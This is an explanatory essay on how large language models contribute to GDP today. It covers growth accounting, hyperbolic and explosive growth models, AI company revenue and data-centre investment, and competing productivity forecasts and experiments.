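# The small share of GDP that comes from language models today, and whether explosive growth could follow

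## GDP, growth rates and the meaning of hyperbolic growth

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce text, such as answers, essays, software and mathematical proofs. Economists disagree about how these programs will affect economic growth, the rate at which the output of a country or the world rises each year. Predictions range from an increase too small to notice to growth ten times faster than today's.

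Everyone in the dispute accepts that language models can edit email, write code and prove theorems, yet account for around one percent of US output, and that the growth statistics look ordinary. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America's economists put AI's aggregate effect so far at 0.1 percent, against global growth of 3.5 percent. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives a 2.4 percent rise in US output per hour worked over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since late 2019 it has grown 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the 2007–2019 business cycle but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. It would be hard to tell from this series alone when the models arrived.

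### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. It includes only final goods and services to avoid counting anything twice. The price of a loaf, for example, already includes the baker's flour. Statisticians avoid double counting by using value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Value added summed over the whole economy equals GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, gives the example of a kayak maker. Its value added is its revenue minus the cost of fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. This amount goes to its employee as pay, to the government as tax and to the owner as profit.

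The same accounting applies to a firm that buys AI services. For example, a translation agency might sell households $1,000,000 of translations a year and buy $100,000 of supplies, so its value added is $900,000. Its staff work 20,000 hours. The agency then subscribes to an AI service for $50,000 a year. The subscription is an intermediate input, like the kayak maker's fibreglass. If the agency translates no more than before, GDP doesn't change, because the agency's value added falls by $50,000 to $850,000 and the AI company adds $50,000 of its own (assuming for simplicity that the AI company buys no inputs).

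Suppose instead that the same staff translate ten percent more in the same hours and at the same prices. Sales rise to $1,100,000, the agency's value added rises to $950,000, and GDP rises by $100,000. The AI company's revenue accounts for only half of that increase. The other half is recorded in the agency's accounts, where statisticians would not label it AI. The revenue of AI companies is therefore a poor guide to what AI adds to output, and can be either too high or too low.

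A company's spending on things that last, such as data centres, counts towards GDP as investment, which is a final use. Training a model also produces something durable, but according to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), companies often book the cost as a running expense, and then it does not count as investment.

The example has so far assumed constant prices. If competition forces the agency to pass its gain on to customers, it sells ten percent more translation for the same $1,000,000. Nominal GDP, which values output at current prices, does not change. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and the usual method, according to BEA's *Glossary* (2016), is to divide the dollar value by a price index. The price of a page has fallen by about nine percent, so the index is 0.909. Dividing $1,000,000 by 0.909 gives about $1,100,000, a real increase of ten percent. Headline growth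 rates are normally real, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the price index.

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. In the steady-price version of the example, the agency's value added per hour rises from $45 to $47.50, a gain of 5.6 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and its growth is the part of output growth that added inputs do not explain. If the agency used the same desks and computers as before, its TFP also rises by 5.6 percent. If it had bought processors and run its own model, part of the gain would be attributed to capital, and TFP would rise by less. For the economy as a whole, the AI company's staff and chips also count as inputs.

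The official US figures use the same split. Labour productivity in private nonfarm business grew 2.2 percent in 2025. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) attributes 0.9 percentage points of this to more capital per hour, 0.4 to changes in the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 to TFP, which don't sum exactly because of rounding. TFP grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and has averaged 0.9 percent a year since 1987. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, so even a sharp rise would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

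Quarterly figures should be read with even more caution. US GDP grew at an annualised 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), and output per hour rose at a 4.9 percent rate, the fastest since 2020. An annualised rate is the growth a full year would bring if the quarter's pace lasted. Actual growth over the three months was about 1.1 percent. The annualised rate had been 2.2 percent one quarter earlier and 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The government first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, and part of the upward revision came from investment in the AI buildout, which is spending on AI and not yet output from it. The productivity figure for the year was also revised, from the 2.1 percent in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent. A routine revision can be larger than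 the whole effect that Bank of America attributes to AI.

### A level effect, a faster exponential and a hyperbola

"AI will raise growth" can mean three quite different things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

The translation agency's ten percent gain is a level effect, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. If every firm in a country made the same gain over ten years, national growth would run about one percentage point higher for that decade and then fall back. The country would stay ten percent richer than it would otherwise have been.

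For growth to stay higher, gains of that size have to keep coming, decade after decade. The economy then grows exponentially at a faster rate. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. An economy that grows by half a percent a year is growing exponentially, even though people often use the word to mean rapid.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This requires a feedback loop in which extra output funds something that speeds up further growth. For example, more output might buy more computers, which might run AI systems that find better ways to produce. According to most reconstructions, the world economy's growth rate rose in roughly this way over the millennia before 1900.

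In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) draws similar distinctions for progress in AI itself. He writes that automating AI development could produce a one-time boost, a steeper slope or a singularity, or merely help sustain the current exponential growth. Similarly, if GDP growth would otherwise have slowed, AI could be supplying a good part of it while the growth rate stayed at 2 percent.

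The table compares the paths, each starting from an output of 100. The level effect adds 10 percent over the first decade to an economy that otherwise grows at 2 percent a year. The hyperbolic path also starts at 2 percent, but its growth rate doubles whenever output doubles.

| Year | Steady 2% | Level effect of 10% | Exponential at 3% | Hyperbola from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
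| 10 | 122 | 134 | 135 | 125 |
| 25 | 165 | 181 | 212 | 200 |
| 40 | 223 | 245 | 332 | 500 |
| 45 | 246 | 271 | 386 | 1,000 |

After ten years, the level effect and the faster exponential are nearly the same because both economies have grown about 3 percent a year. The hyperbola is then the lowest of the three AI paths, and it overtakes the 3 percent exponential only after year 25.

An upward bend in a chart does not show which path an economy is on, because exponentials, hyperbolas and the first half of an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which later flattens out, all bend upward. They differ in their percentage growth rate, which stays constant along an exponential, rises along a hyperbola and falls from the start along a logistic curve.

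### The equation

Write Y for output and t for time. Exponential growth follows

dY/dt = gY

where g is the constant growth rate. The solution is Y = Y₀e^(gt), with Y₀ for output at the start, and the doubling time is 0.693/g, or about 35 years at 2 percent. Output is finite at every date, however far off.

Hyperbolic growth follows

dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with b greater than zero.

Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, aY^b. It now depends on the size of the economy, and b measures how strongly: each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b. Setting b to zero brings back the exponential. To solve the equation, collect the Y terms on one side and integrate, which gives

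Y = Y₀(1 − b g₀ t)^(−1/b)

where g₀ is the initial growth rate, aY₀^b. The bracket shrinks as time passes. It hits zero, and output becomes infinite, at

T = 1/(b g₀).

If b = 1 and initial growth is 2 percent, T is 1/0.02, or 50 years. Output doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after another 6.25. The growth rate doubles each time, from 2 percent to 4, 8 and 16. It equals 1 divided by the product of b and the years left until T, so most of the acceleration comes late. Growth takes 40 years to rise from 2 to 10 percent, and less than seven more to reach 30. When it passes 30 percent, the economy is 15 times its original size and T is a little over three years away.

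How quickly growth accelerates depends heavily on b. With b at 0.5, the first three doublings take about 29, 21 and 15 years, and T is a century away. With b at 0.1, each doubling is only about 7 percent shorter than the one before, and growth does not reach 30 percent for some 467 years. Such an economy is hyperbolic by definition, but over a human lifetime its growth would be nearly exponential. Calling growth hyperbolic is therefore not enough to forecast how soon it will speed up. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth can be read as disagreement about how large b is and whether it will stay above zero for long.

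No real economy reaches infinite output, so T is best read as a date by which the equation must already have stopped holding. The growth rate rises until it meets some limit, such as energy, raw materials, the time it takes to build things or work that only people can do. The equation doesn't show where that limit lies.

### From growth rates to levels

Small differences in a growth rate become large differences in output once they compound. The figures below use yearly compounding.

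| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |

Conversions like these help with predictions that mix rates and levels. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists three. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests growth of perhaps 10–15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gives 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which OODA Loop takes to mean growth of 100 percent a year. But each doubling could take longer than a year. One doubling in a decade requires growth of 7.2 percent a year, and two require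 about 15 percent, the top of Amodei's range.

Explosive growth usually means growth of at least 30 percent a year in gross world product, which is GDP for the whole planet. Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose this threshold because it is ten times the pace of about 3 percent that the world economy has kept up since 1900. National GDP would be a weaker test because a single country can grow very fast for a while by copying technology that others already have. At 30 percent, a decade of ordinary growth would happen in one year. Davidson gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their present pace if other sectors made up the difference.

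Some writers use a lower threshold. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to 20–30 percent a year. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the subject, one speaker calculates that ten years of 20 percent growth in output per person would equal about 90 years at the 2 percent typical of the twentieth century. The difference between 20 and 30 percent is still large. After 15 years, an economy growing at 20 percent would be about 15 times its original size, compared with about 51 times at 30 percent.

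*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) formally defines explosive growth as world product in a year exceeding 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. If the comparison were only with the previous year, a recovery from a catastrophe could qualify. For example, if a war cut output from 100 to 60 and reconstruction lifted it to 78 the next year, growth that year would be 30 percent, but the world would still be poorer than before the war.

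Growth is explosive when it is very fast and hyperbolic when the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so an economy can have either without the other. Steady growth of 30 percent a year would be explosive but exponential, because the rate stays constant. An economy whose growth rate rose with its size from 2 percent to 8 percent, then stayed there because of an electricity shortage, would have grown hyperbolically for a time but never explosively.

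## How much language models add to GDP today

News reports often conflate AI companies' sales, the industry's spending on data centres and chips, and the increase in its customers' output. In late 2026, the annualised sales of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest companies that specialise in language models, were about 0.4 percent of US GDP. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was about 2.5 percent of GDP. Any productivity gain among users was still too small for economists to separate from everything else that affects the statistics.

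Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the national accounts have no line for AI. Economists therefore base their estimates on company reports, or on wider categories such as software and computers, which include much that has nothing to do with AI.

### What AI companies sell

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The figure comes from its share prospectus, as described in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is not listed on a stock exchange. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the same quarter, citing an unnamed person familiar with the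 matter.

Both companies also have a run rate, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month earlier, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*. The table compares these run rates with a US GDP of about $33.6 trillion, a figure derived from the Harvard economist Furman's estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that $840 billion is about 2.5 percent of GDP.

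| | Third-quarter revenue | A year earlier | Annual run rate | Run rate as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $81 billion | 0.24% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | about $3.8 billion | about $50 billion | 0.15% |
| Together | $27 billion | about $5 billion | about $131 billion | 0.39% |

Combined quarterly sales grew about fivefold in a year, but even if every added dollar had been new US output, GDP would have been only about a quarter of one percent higher. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown, since third-quarter growth would have been about 52 percent without price cuts and discounts worth about $600 million.

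Google, Microsoft, Meta and others also sell services based on language models, but they don't report that revenue separately. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the revenue of the three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, at about $350 billion over four quarters. That is about one percent of US GDP, but it includes sales abroad, and most of it probably still came from conventional services such as web hosting. A full count of AI sales would therefore be well above 0.4 percent, though nobody knows the exact figure.

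Adding up the sales of every company in the chain would count the same money several times. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, and much of that is revenue for cloud companies, which buy chips with some of it. Subtracting the $9.9 billion from Anthropic's sales leaves $7.1 billion, or 42 percent of sales. Anthropic's own value added is probably lower, because it buys other things too. At an annual rate, $7.1 billion a quarter is less than 0.1 percent of US GDP. The part of the $9.9 billion that pays for work done in the United States also counts towards US GDP, but as the value added of data centres and their suppliers.

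The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of what its cloud partners sell on its behalf and books the partners' share as an expense, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some partner sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that this inflates Anthropic's headline revenue relative to its rivals'. The accounting difference doesn't affect value added, because the partners' share is subtracted as a purchased input.

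OpenAI's value added may even be negative. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter on $10 billion of revenue, so its value added would be below zero unless employee pay and depreciation together exceeded the loss. The figure depends heavily on whether statisticians record the cost of training models as investment or as a running expense.

How much a sale adds to GDP also depends on the buyer. Carpinelli and colleagues classify a household's ChatGPT subscription as consumption, a defence department's use of a rented data centre as government spending, and a foreign firm's purchase from a US data centre as an export. All of these are final uses. They classify a US company's subscription for its staff as an intermediate input, so, as with the translation agency, total output rises only if the company produces more with it.

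In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues assumed that final users bought a large share of AI services, because few firms outside the AI industry had adopted them. This assumption is now less plausible, since businesses account for about half of OpenAI's revenue and Futurum Group attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to business customers. Apart from sales to foreign firms, most of the two companies' revenue is probably now a cost to other producers.

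### Data centres, chips and imports

Estimates of the construction boom's contribution to the economy range from 0.3 percent of GDP to a third or more of recent growth. Most of the gap comes from differences in how economists treat imports and from comparing a level of GDP with a rate of growth.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a new data centre, paying $25 million to local builders and $75 million for servers from abroad. GDP is consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million, which is the value of what people in the country produced. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes foreign output, not because they harm the economy.

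| | Counting all investment | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to spending or output | $100 million | $25 million |
| Contribution to growth that year | 1 percentage point | 0.25 percentage points |
| Share of growth, if GDP grew 2% | one half | one eighth |

If the company spends the same amount the next year, GDP is again $25 million higher than it would have been without the project. But the project adds nothing to GDP growth that year, because a building boom adds to growth only while spending keeps rising.

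Furman uses FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996, to compare the American economy with and without the boom. The boom here is spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction above its 2015–2022 trend. It began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 percent of this extra spending, with close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and only about 10 percent for construction. On that assumption, imports account for about one percentage point of the 1.3, and domestic production for the remaining 0.3.

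The model also includes effects on the rest of the economy. Extra demand leads to more hiring and spending, but the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. GDP is about 0.3 percent higher than it would be without the boom, and unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points lower. Domestic producers initially received the same 0.3 percent of GDP, so the knock-on effects have roughly cancelled out so far.

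Rising share prices roughly double the buildout's effect on GDP, because households that own shares tend to spend more when those shares rise. Seven companies tied to the buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. Including the stock market effect, the buildout raises GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The stock market effect could reverse quickly. If the building boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

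Furman cautions that this is one model and "not the definitive truth". The model leaves out productivity gains, both from using AI and from the new equipment itself. Its results also depend on how spending changes. If extra spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, where it is heading by the end of 2026, the effect excluding the stock market rises to about 0.45 percent of GDP by the end of 2028. If spending instead keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect reaches about 0.7 percent.

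Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The article gives no method, but estimates that don't subtract imports are typically about this size. Slok's figure isn't comparable to Furman's 1.3 percent, which is the level that extra spending reached after more than two years. Furman's 0.3 percent effect on GDP built up over the same period, so it amounts to about 0.13 percentage points of growth a year, roughly a tenth of Slok's figure.

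Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, collect similar estimates from 2025. JPMorgan attributed 1.1 percentage points of growth to AI capital spending. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, calculated that the AI investment boom would account for 70 percent of growth in the first half of the year if imports were not subtracted. Furman found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in demand over the same months. This is consistent with his later simulation, because American demand includes servers made in Mexico or Taiwan.

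When Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imports, the contribution of technology investment to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 falls from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. They estimate contributions of 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Technology investment averaged around 20 percent of growth over the nine months. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters. Even the smaller figures for technology overstate AI's contribution in one respect, because they include all software and office computers.

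Technology's share of growth also changes when statisticians revise their growth estimates. Carpinelli and colleagues, who use the value added of technology industries instead of investment, attribute about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to technology. Official figures at the time showed the economy shrinking at a 0.6 percent rate in the first quarter and growing at a 3.8 percent rate in the second. The series that Brown charts now shows growth of 0.1 percent and 4 percent. If technology's contribution stayed the same, its share would fall below 30 percent.

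Subtracting imports can also introduce errors. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them, and much server assembly also happens abroad. The price of an imported server therefore includes a return on American design work. If the accounts don't fully record that income as a US export, the calculation removes some American output along with the foreign output. Statisticians may also mistake some servers for intermediate inputs and leave them out of investment. Furman thinks the true import share could be above 75 percent, which would lower his estimate of the effect.

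*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates how much the buildout adds to growth. It counts software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Trade data don't separate equipment for businesses from goods for consumers, so the note scales the trade figures by the share of capital goods. It finds that the buildout made a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the amount varied a lot from quarter to quarter as imports rose and fell. The note also cautions against using the capital spending of big technology firms as a measure of AI. At the end of 2025, for example, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment that Amazon owned.

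None of these tallies shows what would have happened without AI, and Furman's approach has an advantage there. The builders, electricity and savings that go into data centres might otherwise have gone into something else. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending, adjusted for costs, fell 22 percent for factories and 13 percent for offices. Data centres may have displaced some of this spending, but weak demand for offices or a slowdown in factory projects would produce the same figures.

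The buildout could add more to GDP later through the services it produces. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including buildings and cooling. Cloud companies list the rent for one at $6.6–10.1 million a year, and running it costs about $0.2 million a year. A fully used rack would earn back its cost within about a year, so they expected yearly sales of AI services to reach the same order of magnitude as investment within months. Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales have not reached that level, as their combined run rate of $131 billion is less than a third of the roughly $440 billion a year by which spending exceeds Furman's trend. Other providers' sales would narrow the gap. But large customers often negotiate their own prices instead of paying list prices, and OpenAI's losses show that investors as well as customers are paying for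 the computing.

### Productivity among users

Language models could add most to GDP by helping the people and firms that use them produce more. In the latest official figures, GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter and labour productivity rose 2.4 percent over the year, neither of which is far outside the normal range. The quarter itself was strong. BLS reported that business output grew while hours worked did not change.

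BLS first put third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6 percent (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026), then revised it to 4.9 percent. The pace may not last. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites the Atlanta Federal Reserve's running forecast that GDP growth will slow to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter.

Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent, so the year's gain came from the rest of the business sector, which includes the office work where people use language models most. This is weak evidence that AI caused the gain, however, because manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019. The gap between manufacturing and other businesses opened before language models were in wide use.

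*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. The recent pickup, the economists conclude, probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code, including language models). ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The economists also find small and mixed effects on the labour market. They expect large and lasting productivity effects eventually, because AI has the features of a general-purpose technology.

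The pickup started too early for AI to have caused it, but AI could still have helped sustain it. Total productivity growth could stay about the same if a temporary post-pandemic boost faded as AI began to help. Carollo and colleagues also completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. Furman, who wrote in November, sees signs of a small gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

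Comparing industries partly solves this problem, since a boost to the whole economy should affect all of them. Soto and colleagues group industries by how much of their work AI could affect. The high group includes information, finance and professional services, and the low group includes construction, utilities, transport and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the high group, but it was already doing so before generative AI, and the trends have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence that AI was responsible, although industries can also diverge for other reasons.

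Other methods give slightly more favourable results. Highfill and Samuels, who work at the BEA, estimate AI's effect indirectly from industry accounts. Using their baseline model, they find evidence that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but they present this as an early estimate and also test an alternative model. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but it did find gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

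Language models can bring large gains in particular uses while adding almost nothing to total output. Soto and colleagues point out that experiments usually measure a single task, such as how quickly a programmer writes code. If reviewing the code takes as long as before, the firm may ship little more software, but it still has to pay for the AI. Slok has said that these costs are already reducing profit margins at some US companies, and that AI has not yet visibly raised productivity.

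## The view that the effect is small because the savings are small

One explanation for AI's small effect so far is that each task it speeds up is a small part of what an economy pays for. Someone who answers email with AI may save real time, but email takes up little of most working days. Programmers may finish their code much sooner, but they earn a small part of all wages. If this explanation is right, it is no surprise that the statistics show a small effect, because the savings, though real, add up to a fraction of a percent of GDP.

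### Hulten's theorem

Economists usually make this argument with a rule that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in one task,

gain in aggregate productivity = the task's share of total cost × the proportional saving on that task.

If a task that accounts for 3 percent of all costs becomes 10 percent cheaper, the same output takes 0.3 percent fewer resources, and the economy can use the savings to produce about 0.3 percent more. Firms will also do more of the task, but this adds very little when the saving is small. A well-run firm was already getting about as much from an extra dollar spent on this task as from an extra dollar spent on anything else, so moving a few dollars to it gains almost nothing. This calculation assumes competitive markets, where prices reflect costs, and it becomes inaccurate when the changes are large.

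Suppose workers spend 5 percent of their hours on email, do half of it with AI and save a quarter of the time on that half. They save 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625 percent of all hours. If labour makes up 60 percent of costs, the saving is 0.375 percent of costs, and output rises by about 0.4 percent, before subtracting what the AI costs to run. In the United States this would be worth about $126 billion a year, close to the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI. But spread over ten years, the gain is less than 0.04 percentage points a year, which would be very hard to find in the growth figures.

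The gain also raises the level of productivity, not its long-run growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of improvement to the light bulb, which stopped adding to productivity growth once workplaces had installed it. Once everyone uses AI for email, the only way to gain more is to save more time on it. Even if email took no time at all, the total gain in this example would be 3 percent.

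The same calculation for software starts with developers' pay. In BLS's 2023 wage survey, about 1.66 million software developers earned an average of $138,000, compared with $65,000 for all 152 million employees, so developers received about 2.3 percent of all wages. If they spend half their time writing code and AI halves that time, output rises by 0.023 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.35 percent, where 0.6 is labor's share of costs. If AI did all their work for free, the saving would be 1.4 percent of costs.

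The formula measures a task by what firms pay for it, so the figure can be low even though almost every business depends on software. The formula also assumes that firms want roughly the same amount of software as before, which becomes less plausible as software gets cheaper.

### The same formula with different inputs

A full estimate has to cover every task that AI can help with, not only email and code. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies four numbers: the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using AI is worth the cost, the average labour saving on them, and labour's share of their cost. The result, which Acemoglu first circulated in 2024, is that AI raises TFP by only about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

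Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain about ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two calculations side by side. The last column of the table below divides the gap among the four inputs, using logarithms because the inputs are multiplied together.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
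|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those tasks worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Labour saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

Nearly half of the gap comes from the first input. Acemoglu takes his 20 percent from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks by how much a language model could help with them. Aghion and Bunel take 60 percent from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities each job requires. An ability-based measure will probably count more jobs, because most office work requires reading and reasoning even where AI can't do the specific task. The 60 percent is also a share of tasks, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

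Both calculations take their second input from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues found that at the prices of the time, US firms would save money by automating only 23 percent of the vision tasks that AI could do. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel point out that computing has been getting about 22 percent cheaper each year, which would bring the share to around 50 percent after ten years. Their argument is stronger, because a decade of falling prices would probably make some new uses worthwhile. It is uncertain whether results for computer vision carry over to language models.

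The estimates of labour savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu averages a study of writing and a study of customer support to get 27 percent. He leaves out a programming experiment with a much larger effect because it tested one very narrow task. Aghion and Bunel include it and use 40 percent. They also treat higher productivity as an equal cut in cost, but a worker who produces 40 percent more per hour needs only 29 percent less time for the same work. If the whole 40 percent were extra output per hour, their ten-year gain would be 4.9 percent.

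Aghion and Bunel put little weight on any single number. With the lowest and highest values they consider plausible, the formula gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They also try a different method, which assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. This method gives 1.3 points a year if AI matches electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it matches computers in the United States around 2000.

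A 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, falls between the two. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon estimates that AI could affect 40 percent of GDP and that 23 percent of this will eventually be worth automating. He assumes a labour saving of 25 percent that rises to 40 percent over the coming decades. GDP is then 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The effect on annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades to less than 0.04 points. This small effect persists because the industries that use AI most also tend to grow faster.

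Arnon's 40 percent is twice Acemoglu's figure, yet both come from the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups and gave each group a score. The group of tasks where AI can do between 50 and 90 percent of the work has a score of 0.5. Acemoglu takes this score to mean that AI can do half of the work, and he leaves the group out because he counts only tasks where AI can do more than half. Arnon uses the original definition and includes the group with a weight of 70 percent. He also gives more weight to tasks where AI can do 90 to 99 percent of the work. The size of the forecast therefore depends a good deal on how an economist interprets the ratings.

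The differences between the forecasts matter. TFP has grown by 0.9 percent a year since 1987. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation in that rate, while Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 would raise it by about three quarters. None of the three forecasts comes close to explosive growth.

### Experiments on single tasks

The experiments behind these forecasts used models that are several generations old. In Noy and Zhang's 2023 study, people doing basic professional writing with ChatGPT worked about 40 percent faster, and the quality of their work rose 18 percent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a US customer-service firm that gradually gave its staff an AI assistant to suggest replies during online chats. Productivity rose 14 percent in the first month and, according to Aghion and Bunel, the gain settled at around 25 percent after three months.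 Peng and colleagues found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished a JavaScript task 56 percent faster. In a later study by Cui and colleagues, the gain was smaller, with software developers completing 26 percent more tasks.

All of these studies tested AI on work that suited it. They show that AI can save a lot of time on such work, but they don't measure how much of a job that work makes up.

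METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, found instead that AI slowed experienced developers down. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces a summary of the design. In the first half of 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

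Later results suggest that AI saves time, but the evidence is weaker. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the ten returning developers and 4 percent for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

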